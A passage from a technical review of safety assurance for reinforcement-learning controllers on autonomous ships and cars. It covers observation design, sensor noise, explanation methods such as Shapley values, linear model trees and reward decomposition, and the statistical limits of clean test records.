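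A policy can also work out a missing speed from past readings. In the harbour example, the distances to the fast and slow ferries differ by only 2 m after one second, but by 20 m after ten. Engineers can give the policy a stack of recent observations, use a network with memory, or run a separate tracking filter. History matters even more in *Depth-Constrained ASV Navigation with Deep RL and Limited Sensing* (2025), where the vessel has a single echo sounder that measures depth only at its current position. The system builds a probabilistic model from those readings to estimate where nearby shallows are.

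Engineers can also give the policy a computed measure of collision risk. If r is the other vessel's relative position and v its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time t* = −(r·v)/|v|², at a distance of |r + t*v|. The distance is 179 m for the fast ferry and zero for the slow one, so this distance alone distinguishes the two situations. But the formula assumes that both vessels hold their course and speed, so the result is misleading for a ferry about to turn into its berth.

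Zhao, Yu and Fu, in *A Comparative Study of Reinforcement Learning-based Collision Avoidance*, put closest approach in the reward instead. Their reward penalizes the tanker when the predicted closest approach is below 200 m and the other ship is within 900 m. The policy receives the other ship's relative position and speed, which is enough to anticipate the penalty. Reviewers can apply the same check to any design by listing every quantity in the reward and asking whether the policy could work it out from its observations.

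Some ship controllers receive the type of COLREGs encounter as an input, according to a comparison in *Deep reinforcement learning model for Multi-Ship collision avoidance decision making*. The encounter type can change abruptly when a bearing crosses a boundary, and a manoeuvre based on it can change abruptly too.

### Nine sectors in the Trondheim fjord

In *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms’ Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*, Larsen, Teigen and colleagues (2021) found a case where reducing the sensor input probably did harm. They compared PPO with three other algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on a simulated vessel that had to follow a path to a goal 8 km away. The hardest training course had 11 fixed obstacles and 17 moving ones.

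The vessel had 180 range sensors reaching 1.5 km. Feasibility pooling reduced their readings to nine sectors, each of which also included the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle. The policy had no memory. Each algorithm trained for 1.5 million one-second steps. The team then ran 100 test episodes per setting, on the training course and in three stretches of the Trondheim fjord recreated from terrain data and recorded ship traffic.

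The first reward penalised closeness to obstacles as well as collisions. With it, PPO completed over 95% of the path on average in every training environment. The other three algorithms never averaged more than 50% when there were obstacles, and the vessel often stopped in front of one until time ran out. The second reward dropped the closeness penalty and cut the collision penalty from 10,000 to 1,000. On the hardest training course, average progress rose from near zero to 84% for DDPG and 90% for TD3.

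The new policies did much worse at Sorbuoya, a stretch of the fjord with many small islands. PPO had made good progress there under the old reward, but made considerably less under the new one. In the plotted sample run, all four vessels failed to get through.

Larsen and colleagues blame the combination of sector reduction and unfamiliar surroundings. Fixed obstacles in training had an average radius of 300 m, whereas some of the islands were 30 to 50 m across. A sector containing such a small island looks clear until the vessel is close, when the reading suddenly drops from 1.5 km to the true distance. If the vessel turns and the island falls on the line between two sectors, the island disappears from the observation. The policy has no memory, so it then acts as though the island had never been there.

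This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by retraining with more sectors or smaller islands. It also suggests that the second reward may only have needed longer training. PPO had performed well with the same nine sectors when the reward included a closeness penalty, which probably kept the vessel far enough away for the blind spots not to matter. People who favour starting with the reward could therefore cite this study too.

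Hao's experiment supports them on this point. The closeness penalty kept its advantage even after Hao added each pillar's position and clearance to the observation, so a good observation was not enough without a good reward. Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 to 50 didn't replace the closeness penalty either, since it produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The arm's task was far simpler than navigating a fjord, but it directly tested obstacles of an unfamiliar size.

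### Supplying the noise level

Sensor readings are noisy, and how cautious a vessel should be depends on how noisy they are. In *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024) gave one policy the variance of the noise along with the noisy readings, and trained a second policy in the same way without the variance. They simulated a 175 m container ship with 41 lidar readings and a single fixed obstacle of 100 m radius on its straight path. At the start of each training episode, the simulator drew a noise variance between 0 and 25 m², which means a typical error of up to 5 m per reading.

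The team measured each policy's robustness by raising the noise until the policy failed one of two tests. Before detecting the obstacle, the ship had to stay within 12.7 m (half its own width) of its path. While the ship was passing the obstacle, its smallest distance reading had to stay above 12.7 m.

| Noise variance (m²) | Smallest distance, variance supplied (m) | Smallest distance, variance withheld (m) |
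|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.4 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 42.9 | 19.6 |
| 30 | 50.2 | 17.0 |
| 40 | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 58.1 | 11.4 |

The policy that observed the variance passed both tests up to a variance of 58, 132% above the training maximum, and then failed by straying from its path too early. The other policy failed the distance test at 44, 76% above the maximum. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so these variances correspond to errors only 52% and 33% above the training maximum.

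The last column probably exaggerates the danger. The distances appear to be lidar readings with the noise included, so the smallest one falls as noise increases even if the ship follows the same path. At every noise level, the drop from 31.8 m is between 2.6 and 2.9 times the typical error, as one would expect if the path had not changed. Lee and colleagues also report that this policy's manoeuvres hardly changed. Its true clearance may have stayed near 32 m throughout. The figures for the other policy are more convincing, because its smallest reading rose even though noise lowers that reading, which means the ship was steering wider.

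They also varied the actual noise and the reported noise separately. When the lidar was at its noisiest but the reported variance was zero, the ship made the smaller turn it normally made in clean conditions, with a more erratic rudder. When the lidar was perfect but the reported variance was 25, it made the wide turn. Its caution depended on the reported variance, so if that value were too low in fog, the ship would lose its caution when it needed it.

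Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, address faulty reports of this kind. Their vessel tracks other ships with a Kalman filter, which estimates each ship's motion and the likely error in that estimate. The error estimate can be too low if the filter's assumptions are wrong. The team therefore compares the predicted errors with statistics on actual ones and gives less weight during training to samples where the two disagree. In simulation, the vessel succeeded in 82.0% of trials with ten other ships, which was more ships than it was trained with. The system also had a separate layer that corrects unsafe actions, so the 82.0% doesn't measure the benefit of the weighting alone.

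### Simulated and real sensors

Lee and colleagues' simulator uses Gaussian noise, which scatters errors symmetrically around the true distance. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings cuts a typical error of 5 m to 1 m. But averaging won't remove the errors that fog and spray cause. Lee and colleagues explain that water droplets can absorb the laser beam, so that the lidar misses an obstacle, or reflect it, so that the lidar detects an obstacle in empty air. The simulator also adds noise only to distances, not angles. The team list both this and the Gaussian noise as limitations.

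Larsen and colleagues left out wind, waves and currents, and thought their controllers were unlikely to transfer well to the physical model ship whose dynamics they had simulated. Safety engineers for the harbour vessel should therefore treat results with simulated noise as evidence only of how the policy responds to that noise. To check whether the results hold in the real harbour, they could record lidar and AIS data there in rain, fog and glare, replay the recordings through the policy, and compare the pattern of errors with the simulator's.

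### When extra observations do harm

Giving a controller more information can make it perform worse. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) reports on 110 policies trained to control one spacecraft as it inspects another. Added sensors generally helped, but a counter showing how many points the craft had inspected slowed learning and produced worse policies.

An extra input is more dangerous when it merely accompanies the right action in the training data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the standard example, in which a network learns to drive by imitating human drivers from camera images that include the dashboard. The brake indicator is lit whenever the human is braking. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it won't start braking for a pedestrian while the light is off,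 an error researchers call *causal confusion*.

Past readings cause the same problem. Suppose a human driver waits at a red light for 60 seconds, recorded at ten frames per second. A network that always repeats the previous action gets 599 of the 600 frames right, missing only the one where the car sets off. When that network drives, it stays at the light. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this habit the "copycat problem", and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) tries to fix the resulting inertia.

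*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) cites results from Wang and colleagues showing that ordinary validation, based on prediction scores alone, can favor the worse driving network. They trained networks with and without the car's past positions as input. The network with the history predicted recorded human driving better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better. But when the networks drove, it did about twice as badly on each of three measures.

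Newer driving models have not eliminated the problem, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls a persistent challenge. The paper lists several countermeasures. ChauffeurNet randomly drops the car's past motion during training so that the network can't depend on it. RAD adds reinforcement learning in a reconstructed 3D environment, where the network's actions affect what happens next. The paper itself proposes using the perception system's outputs to supervise the planner. An assurance case for a driving network first trained by imitation should therefore state which history the network receives and include tests in which the network itself drives.

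If the reward favours progress, reinforcement learning penalises a policy for staying at a green light. But it has a related weakness, *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions because that goal matched the right one during training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence and warns that measures which normally improve generalisation may fail or do harm in such cases. If a harbour policy slows down for the 900 m mark instead of the ferry, more practice on the same course would only make it slow down more smoothly.

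*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training can help. But the variation has to be common enough to affect what the policy learns. If the ferry crosses somewhere else on one training trip in 1,000 and each resulting collision loses 1,000 points, the bad habit lowers the average score by only one point per trip. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training on randomly varied grid worlds still produced goal misgeneralization. Methods based on *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own, were more robust because they concentrate on the situations where the policy falls furthest short, though they were not perfect.

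Another remedy is to change what the policy observes. The harbour policy needs its distance to the berth only for the final approach, so the engineers could cap that reading at 100 m. The policy then couldn't use it to detect the 900 m mark. It might still identify the place from the shape of the quay in its lidar readings, so the engineers should also move the ferry's crossing point in tests.

### Claims and tests for an assurance case

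Observation design can support three claims in a safety case, and each needs its own test. The data requirements in AMLAS-RL would be a natural place to record them.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Every hazard has an observable cue | Search the simulator for pairs of situations with nearly identical observations but different safe actions |
| The cue arrives in time | Measure the detection distance and delay on the real equipment, then compare them with the distance needed to stop or turn |
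| The system detects the loss of the cue | Block, freeze or corrupt each input and time the alarm |

The search for matching pairs would have found the two ferries at the start of this section. The search should also cover every size of obstacle in the operational design domain, at every bearing and range, because Sorbuoya's islands caused trouble only at certain distances and angles.

Lee and colleagues' container ship shows that a lidar's maximum range can overstate the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle. The ship travels forward about 958 m in a turn at maximum rudder, and its lidar reached 1,341 m, or 1.4 times that distance. But the beams were 5.63 degrees apart, so at full range the lidar was certain to detect only obstacles with a radius above 65.8 m. An obstacle of 30 m radius could sit between two beams until it was about 610 m away, which is less than the 958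 m needed for the turn. A smaller turn might still avoid the obstacle, but the lidar's range alone does not prove that the ship has enough room.

For the harbour vessel, assume that AIS data arrives ten seconds late and that stopping takes 45 m. To stop 150 m short of the ferry's track, the vessel must have the ferry in its data while the vessel is still 225 m from that track, or 75 seconds from the crossing point. A ferry on a collision course at 6 metres per second is then about 500 m away. AIS can easily cover that distance, but a typical lidar reaches only a few hundred metres, so the timing claim for fast ferries depends on AIS.

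Losing AIS data is a hazard in itself. If the data freezes, the policy keeps receiving a ferry's last reported position and speed, which still look plausible. Engineers can detect this by comparing the reported speed with the change in position, since a ferry travelling at 6 metres per second should move 60 metres in ten seconds. Lidar needs a similar safeguard, because a failed beam that returns its maximum range looks the same as open water. Engineers should add a flag that marks each reading as valid or invalid, and include sensor failures in training if they expect the policy to respond to the flag.

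A policy can still ignore a cue that passes all three tests. One way to check is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input influenced an action. A more direct test is to take the observation from the first ferry encounter, change only the ferry's speed from 6 to 2 metres per second, and see whether the policy cuts the thrust.

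## The case for explaining the trained controller

Suppose the harbour vessel fails that last test and keeps its thrust on for the slow ferry as well as the fast one. The builders know that the policy is unsafe, but they can't read the cause from its weights. They could change something, retrain and test again, but that is the trial-and-error design that worried Knox and colleagues. People who favour explanation would first find out what the policy was responding to.

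An officer supervising the vessel needs an explanation more urgently. If a display shows that the system plans to turn because of the ferry, the officer can leave it alone. If the display shows that the ferry has no influence on the planned action, the officer can take over before the problem is visible in the vessel's track.

After a collision with a ferry, an investigator has to find out why the vessel sailed on. The ferry may have been missing from the policy's input data, or it may have been present without affecting the policy's actions. Or the reward may have penalized slowing down too heavily. The vessel's track could look the same in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

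The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, gives most weight to the needs of investigators. Its report *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), based on an expert roundtable in January 2023, recommends that AI in vehicles remain explainable because this "ensures that identified risks do not resurface". By explainable, it means that people can tell how specific inputs led to a specific decision. The report takes aviation as its model, where investigators study each crash and the whole industry applies the lessons. It is hard to learn from crashes in this way if investigators cannot tell why an automated car turned into a bicycle lane.

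ITF only partly supports post-hoc explanation, however. It would rather have manufacturers build understandable models from the start than explain black boxes afterwards, and it advises against making explainability central to an assessment. One passage describes explainability as falling when performance rises, while another reports the roundtable's view that the two need not conflict. But builders who already have a trained network can only explain it as it is or replace it.

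### Dividing the credit among the inputs

The best-known method of feature attribution uses *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among its participants. Here the participants are the policy's n inputs, which form the set N. Let v(C) be the policy's output when only the inputs in the group C are known and the others are averaged out. The credit for input i is

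φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum covers every group C that leaves out i. In other words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how far the output moves when i is revealed, and average over every possible order.

Two inputs can be taken in only two orders. Suppose the inputs are the ferry's position and speed, and the output is the cut in thrust as a percentage of full power.

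| Inputs known | Cut in thrust |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Position only | 30% |
| Speed only | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

If position comes first, it adds 20 points and speed then adds 50. If speed comes first, it adds 10 and position then adds 60. Averaging the two orders gives position (20 + 60)/2 = 40 points and speed (50 + 10)/2 = 30, which add up to the full 70-point difference between 10% and 80%.

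Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, list the four conditions that only this formula satisfies:

- The credits add up to the total change in output.
- Two inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit.
- An input that never changes the output gets zero.
- If two models are combined as a weighted sum, the credits combine in the same way.

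The zero condition matters most for debugging, because it suggests that an input the policy doesn't use will get no credit. Whether that holds depends on how the engineer averages out the unknown inputs. Suppose a policy uses only a ferry's position, cutting thrust by 80% if the ferry is near and not at all if it is distant. Half of all ferries are near, but three-quarters of slow ferries are. The ferry in this example is near and slow.

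One common method of computing Shapley values fills in the missing position from ferries of the same speed. Knowing only that the ferry is slow then raises the expected cut from 40% to 60%, so speed gets a Shapley value of (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points although the policy never uses it. The other common method fills in the position from all ferries, and speed correctly gets zero. This is better for finding ignored inputs, but it can test the policy on combinations that never occur, such as a ferry at full speed against the quay. An assurance case that cites Shapley values should state which method produced them.

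The safety case should also state which output its explanations cover. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier work often confused an agent's behaviour with its results or with predictions of those results. For example, a network that predicts the return might respond strongly to the ferry's speed while the policy ignores it.

The harbour vessel's observation has about 46 numbers, which form some 70 trillion possible groups, so engineers have to approximate the Shapley values. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to do this: Kernel SHAP, which works on any model, and DeepSHAP, which works only on neural networks. It also explains that researchers study the policy as a whole by calculating the values for every state in one or many episodes.

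*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which concerns industrial compressed air, uses the results at three levels of detail. For the harbour ferry, averages over many trips would show which inputs usually matter. A scatter plot of the ferry's speed against the credit given to speed would show whether the policy's response makes physical sense, and a flat line at zero would suggest that speed does not affect the policy's decisions. A chart for a single moment would help explain one puzzling decision.

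### A simpler model of the policy

Engineers can also train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy and is easier to read. *ReShap* (2026) fits three kinds of surrogate to the states that an agent visits: a decision tree for if–then rules, a linear regression for direct weights, and a logistic regression for action probabilities.

The most detailed example for vessels is *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2021), which explains a policy that steers a simulated vessel to a berth in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 m away. The policy is a PPO-trained network with two hidden layers of 400 units. Its inputs describe the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, its velocities and the nearest obstacle. Its five outputs set the force and angle of each of two thrusters at the back and the force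 of one at the front.

A *linear model tree* divides the possible situations into regions and uses simple linear formulas within each. The team built theirs as follows.

1. They ran the policy from 1,000 starting points and recorded its inputs and outputs. Runs from 800 points supplied the building data, 50 were for validation and 150 for testing.
2. The program tried splitting the data on one input at a time, for example at a certain distance from the berth, with candidate thresholds spread across that input's range.
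3. For each half, it fitted a linear formula for every thruster command by least squares. It kept the split with the smallest total squared error against the policy's own commands.
4. It went on splitting until the tree reached its maximum number of end regions, called leaves, or no valid split remained.

An earlier version of the method could split on any input at any point. The new version considered position and heading first, then the obstacle, then the velocities, which is closer to the logic of a guidance system. This order shortened the search and produced smaller, more accurate trees.

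| Method | Leaves | Levels to the deepest leaf | Average error, across the five commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any input at any split | 467 | 16 | 3.8% to 7.8% of the command's range |
| Ordered inputs | 100 | 11 | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| Ordered inputs | 312 | 12 | 1.3% to 2.2% |

With ordered inputs, building a tree with 50 leaves took 118 seconds instead of 171, and building one with ten leaves took 53 seconds instead of 75. The new version also didn't need the ten rounds of sampling and building that the team had used before.

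Letting a tree steer the vessel is a stricter test than measuring these seemingly small errors. The 312-leaf tree docked successfully from some starting points. On a path close to the harbour walls, the policy docked but all three trees failed. (In another hard manoeuvre, both ordered trees completed the docking according to the paper's text, but the captions record failures.) Errors of 2% can evidently add up to a different result where there is little room. A safety case should therefore report a surrogate's error near obstacles separately from its average error.

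Nor can anyone take in a tree with 312 leaves at a glance, as Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge. Their explanations come from the single leaf that applies at the moment. Each input's importance is its weight times its value, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such terms:

I_F = w_F x_F / Σ |w_f x_f|

If distance contributes +30 kN to a thruster's force and speed contributes −10 kN, their importances are 75% and −25%. The formula leaves out the splits that led to the leaf, although they helped determine the command, and it gives no explanation where a leaf's output is constant. An input whose value is zero also gets no importance, even if the vessel would act very differently at another value. For example, a heading error of zero gets no importance even if the policy is using a lot of control effort to keep it there.

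The tree runs alongside the policy in real time, and the team designed separate displays for developers and seafarers. Developers, who have time to study the details, get plots of the vessel's state, its commands and the importance of each input over a whole episode, with shading wherever the tree and policy disagree. Seafarers have little time and many other things to watch, so their display shows the thruster forces on a picture of the vessel and combines the importances into four bars, for distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading.

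Seafarers and developers have not yet tested the displays meant for them, and the paper leaves both evaluations to later work. It therefore gives an approver evidence of how closely a tree can imitate a docking policy, but not of whether the four bars would help anyone intervene in time.

### A separate value for each part of the reward

The reward is usually a sum of several parts, and *reward decomposition* keeps them separate in the explanation. Many training methods use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Because the reward is a sum, the critic can estimate a separate value for each part.

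For the harbour vessel meeting a slow ferry, the estimates might be:

| Action | Progress | Ferry safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the thrust on | +12 | −30 | −18 |
| Cut the thrust | +7 | −2 | +5 |

Cutting the thrust gives up 5 points of progress to gain 28 points of safety, so the controller slows down because of the ferry. If a faulty controller estimated ferry safety at −2 in both rows, its engineers would know that the critic had not learned to expect danger from a slow ferry.

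Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built this separation into a controller at Osaka Metropolitan University. They used DDPG, in which one network, the actor, chooses the rudder angle and a critic judges it during training. Their critic has one part for sailing to a waypoint and another that it applies to each other ship in turn:

Q = Q_waypoint + Q_ship 1 + Q_ship 2 + …

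Each part receives only the data for its own task. Both learn from the combined reward, so the designers don't have to provide a separate training signal for each.

This separation is only approximate. The ship receives a reward bonus for turning towards the waypoint only when no other ship is inside an exclusive area around it. The waypoint part has no data about other ships, so its output can't reflect whether the bonus applies. The critic also scores each ship separately, so it can't fully represent the danger from two ships that are harmless individually but together leave no way through.

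In training, the simulated ship met zero to six other ships. The simulator placed each one on course for a collision 10 to 30 minutes later, then shifted its position by up to 1 km and its course by up to 30 degrees. The controller could turn the rudder up to 5 degrees either way, every five seconds, for 20 minutes. Training took 10 million steps. The exclusive area extended 6.4 ship lengths ahead, 3.2 to starboard, and 1.6 to port and astern.

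The first display colours the other ships' tracks by the level of danger the critic assigns them. A second compares, for each part of the critic, the value of the chosen action with that of sailing straight on. In one encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the value for avoiding collisions rose. At 750 seconds it turned left, which raised the value for reaching the waypoint and lowered the value for avoiding collisions. A supervisor could read the second turn as a return to the route that slightly increased the danger.

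The last display uses *attention*, a set of weights the actor uses to combine its data about the other ships. The weights add up to 1, so some ship gets a large share even when none is dangerous. In one run, nearly all the attention went to an overtaking ship after the danger had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto therefore multiply each ship's attention by its danger value and call the result "intention".

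Yoshioka and Hashimoto evaluated the system by plotting sample encounters in simulation, in which the other ships stayed out of the exclusive area. They report no collision rate over a large set of trips and no comparison with a controller without the extra parts. The two measures of the ship's intention followed a similar trend at about 600 seconds but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. They leave evaluation by experts to future work, so their conclusion that seafarers can understand the system is untested.

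The critic's estimates also need careful interpretation because the actor is a separate network. They predict the returns from different actions, which helps engineers find faults in training, but they don't show which calculations inside the actor produced the rudder command.

### Asking what would change the action

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the situation that would have produced a different action. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change:

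minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to π(x′) = a′

where x is the real observation, x′ the altered one and a′ the other action. For the two ferries, an engineer can keep everything else fixed and lower the ferry's speed until the policy cuts the thrust.

The answer is a number that a reviewer can check. In the earlier encounter, a vessel that holds its speed passes 179 m from a ferry travelling at 6 metres per second, and 120 m from one travelling at 4. The clearance falls below the required 150 m when the ferry is slower than about 4.9 metres per second. If the policy cuts the thrust only for ferries slower than 3 metres per second, the engineer has found that it breaks requirement 2 for ferries travelling at between 3 and about 4.9 metres per second.

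The engineer must keep the altered situation realistic. If the policy also receives a ferry's past positions, lowering only the ferry's reported speed makes it contradict those positions, so the engineer must change them too.

Supervisors are more likely to ask why the system chose one manoeuvre over another they had in mind. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested *contrastive explanations*, which answer such questions, for a ship. The system uses a planner with a hand-written cost function that adds up seven costs, including collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs and changes of course. The system compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. It then reports the cost on which the proposal improves most, expressed as a measure navigators use, such as the closest distance to the other ship.

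These explanations use the same costs that the planner minimised. A learned policy has no such costs. The separate parts of a critic could substitute for them but would be less reliable, for the reasons that apply to the Osaka controller.

Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters on video, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre in each. They accepted it in 12 of the 16 decisions. All four accepted both manoeuvres that involved a single other vessel. When two vessels approached head-on, three declined because they wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule.

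The officers generally rated the explanations as useful, especially for understanding the system's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was enough for a decision, and their answers suggested a higher workload. One hadn't paid much attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough. Another expected explanations to shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand.

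This is better evidence than an untested display, but it comes from four people and has no comparison group without explanations. The experienced officers found the idea helpful, but this doesn't show that they would intervene sooner or more correctly. They could also pause the video, which removed the time pressure that makes the operator's case so strong.

### What three driving agents attended to

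Explanations can also help engineers check whether a change in the reward had the intended effect. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini et al., 2026) compared three driving agents with the same network design and training data. The first had penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The second also had rewards for following its route. The third added terms for comfort and the speed limit, and a penalty that grew as the predicted time to a collision fell below 1.5 seconds.

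The network gave attention weights to 280 items, including other road users, points on the road and points along the planned route. The team measured these weights in short drives based on real scenes from Waymo's data.

| Agent | Attention to route | Attention to other road users | Drives analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations only | 7.1% | not given | 3 |
| With route rewards | 33.5% | 4.2% | 50 |
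| With collision-time penalty and other terms | 16.4% | 5.6% | 50 |

The pattern makes sense because an agent with no reward for following a route has little use for the route, and a penalty for near-collisions makes other vehicles more important. The third agent's attention to other road users also tended to rise with the risk of collision. The correlation within a drive averaged 0.29 over the 31 drives in which the risk varied enough.

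Benabdelouahad and colleagues say the third agent learned a habit of vigilance. In 16 of 26 suitable drives, its attention to other road users during calm periods was higher than the second agent's, by an average of 151%. In the other ten, the difference was absent or reversed. The third agent's reward also had several other new terms, so the difference can't be attributed to the collision-time penalty alone. The attention analysis covers only one training run per reward.

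Eight of the third agent's 50 drives ended early because the car collided or left the road, while none of the second agent's did. On a broader validation set, the two agents had almost identical accuracy, about 97%. A reviewer who looked only at attention might have approved the third agent, which seemed more "vigilant", and missed its worse record on these drives. The team recommends using attention alongside safety testing to check whether a reward has shaped the network as intended, but doesn't claim that attention explains the agents' decisions.

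### From a diagnosis to a repair

Suppose a Shapley analysis attributes almost none of the thrust to the ferry's speed on any trip. Attributions can be wrong, so before redesigning anything, the engineer should change the speed and check whether the thrust changes. If speed can be inferred from past positions, the engineer has to change those too. If the thrust still doesn't respond, the engineer has to decide which part of the design is at fault.

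| Check | Sign of a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Log the speed value that reaches the policy | It is frozen, missing or scaled down to almost nothing | Correct the observation |
| List the ferry speeds used in training | Nearly all lie between 5.5 and 6.5 metres per second | Add slower ferries |
| Calculate the return for keeping the thrust on and for cutting it | Keeping it on scores higher when it is unsafe | Correct the reward |

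The last check requires some arithmetic. A ferry doing 4 metres per second in the earlier encounter would spend 36 seconds within 150 m of a vessel that kept its thrust on. At half a point per second, the penalty is 18 points. If slowing down loses 25 points for the delay, the unsafe action earns the higher reward, and more training with such ferries will not fix it. If all three checks find nothing wrong, the policy may need more training or a larger network.

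The attribution doesn't show which of these repairs is needed, because the same near-zero credit would appear in every case. It does narrow the search from the whole controller to the handling of one input. The engineer still needs the reward formula, the input logs and the training scenarios to find the cause, so people who favour explanation also have reason to want good design records.

A systematic test of ferry speeds would have found this fault without any explanation, but somebody has to think of varying the speed. For the policy that slows down at the 900 m mark, an attribution that gave most of the credit to the distance from the berth would prompt an engineer to move the ferry. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be fully reliable, because a false lead results only in an extra test. It has to meet a much higher standard if a safety case cites it as proof that the policy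 has no such fault.

No published case from cars or ships seems to document the full process of using an explanation to find a fault, changing the design and showing that the retrained controller was better. A wider search might find one, and companies may keep their own cases private. The docking team propose their plots as a way for developers to find faults, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues come closest to a demonstration by linking differences in attention to differences in reward, but neither study reports all three steps.

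A convincing study would need to compare two groups of engineers repairing the same faulty controllers, one with explanations and one with only test results and design records. It could measure how often each group found the real cause and how many retraining runs each needed. Each repaired controller would also have to go through the full set of tests again, because retraining to fix the response to a slow ferry can change how the vessel handles a barge.

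## The case for testing behaviour and limiting it at run time

If every repaired controller has to repeat the full set of tests anyway, some engineers would skip the diagnosis and spend the money on testing. They argue that collisions hurt passengers whether or not anyone can interpret the network that caused them. Licensing examiners already assess human drivers by watching them drive, without studying how their brains produce that behaviour.

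Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at the University of Michigan, make this case for cars in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They want independent testers to treat the vehicle as a black box and judge it by how it responds to traffic and whether it creates new hazards. The same test then applies to hand-written code and to a single network, and the manufacturer doesn't have to disclose either. They also cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testing only unusual situations would miss most of the problem. Alex Kendall's "behavioral safety case" for Wayve starts from a similar idea.

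Tests can't cover everything, so people who hold this view usually want a run-time limiter as well.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the harbour vessel mishandles a share p of its ferry encounters. The chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean encounters, the limit is 0.1%. A vessel with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record.

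A perfect score on a small set of tests looks weak by this measure. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports correct behaviour in all 100 test episodes for each of three types of encounter. For each type, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 3%, or about one mishandled encounter in 33. The paper also warns that success in isolated encounters may not carry over to more complex ones.

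The formula also assumes that the encounters are independent and come from the same mix the vessel will meet in service. If the ferry crosses at the same place and speed in every run, 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than one.

The small safety case for the harbour vessel relied on 10,000 simulated trips. If none of them involved a collision, they would support an upper limit of about one collision per 6,700 km. Demonstrating a target rate of one per million kilometres would require 3 million kilometres without a collision, or 1.5 million trips. At 670 seconds a trip, a real vessel would have to sail day and night for 32 years to complete them.

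Deaths on the road are rarer still. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, mostly on city streets and excluding freeways. That is one per 45 million miles (73 million km). A driverless fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles (219 million km) without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. Even a fleet twice as safe as those drivers would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of completing it without one. If the fleet had one fatal crash, it would need about 215 million miles to show the same thing.

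These limits apply only to the version of the policy that made the trips. Retraining can change any of the weights, so strictly the count of clean trips goes back to zero. Say the old version of the harbour policy had 3,000 clean encounters and the new one has had 300. The upper limit is 0.09% if the old encounters still count and 1% if they don't. Engineers could argue that an update didn't affect ferry encounters, but that is hard to show when the policy has no line of code about ferries. A road fleet driving 5 million miles a week would take half a year to collect 136 million miles, so a developer that released new software every month would never finish the count for any version.

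### Scenario tests and hostile traffic

Testers can learn more per trip by choosing difficult situations. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the Michigan group tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills in a simulated copy of the university's test track. To test how it responds when a vehicle cuts in, they worked out how the gap and relative speed vary across 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic. They graded possible cut-ins by how hard the car would have to brake. High-risk cut-ins required braking that fewer than 1% of the recorded drivers had used. They ran each case three times, and the system failed the skill if it collided even once.

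Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, with collisions in under 3% of cases. It was overcautious in most of the skills it passed.

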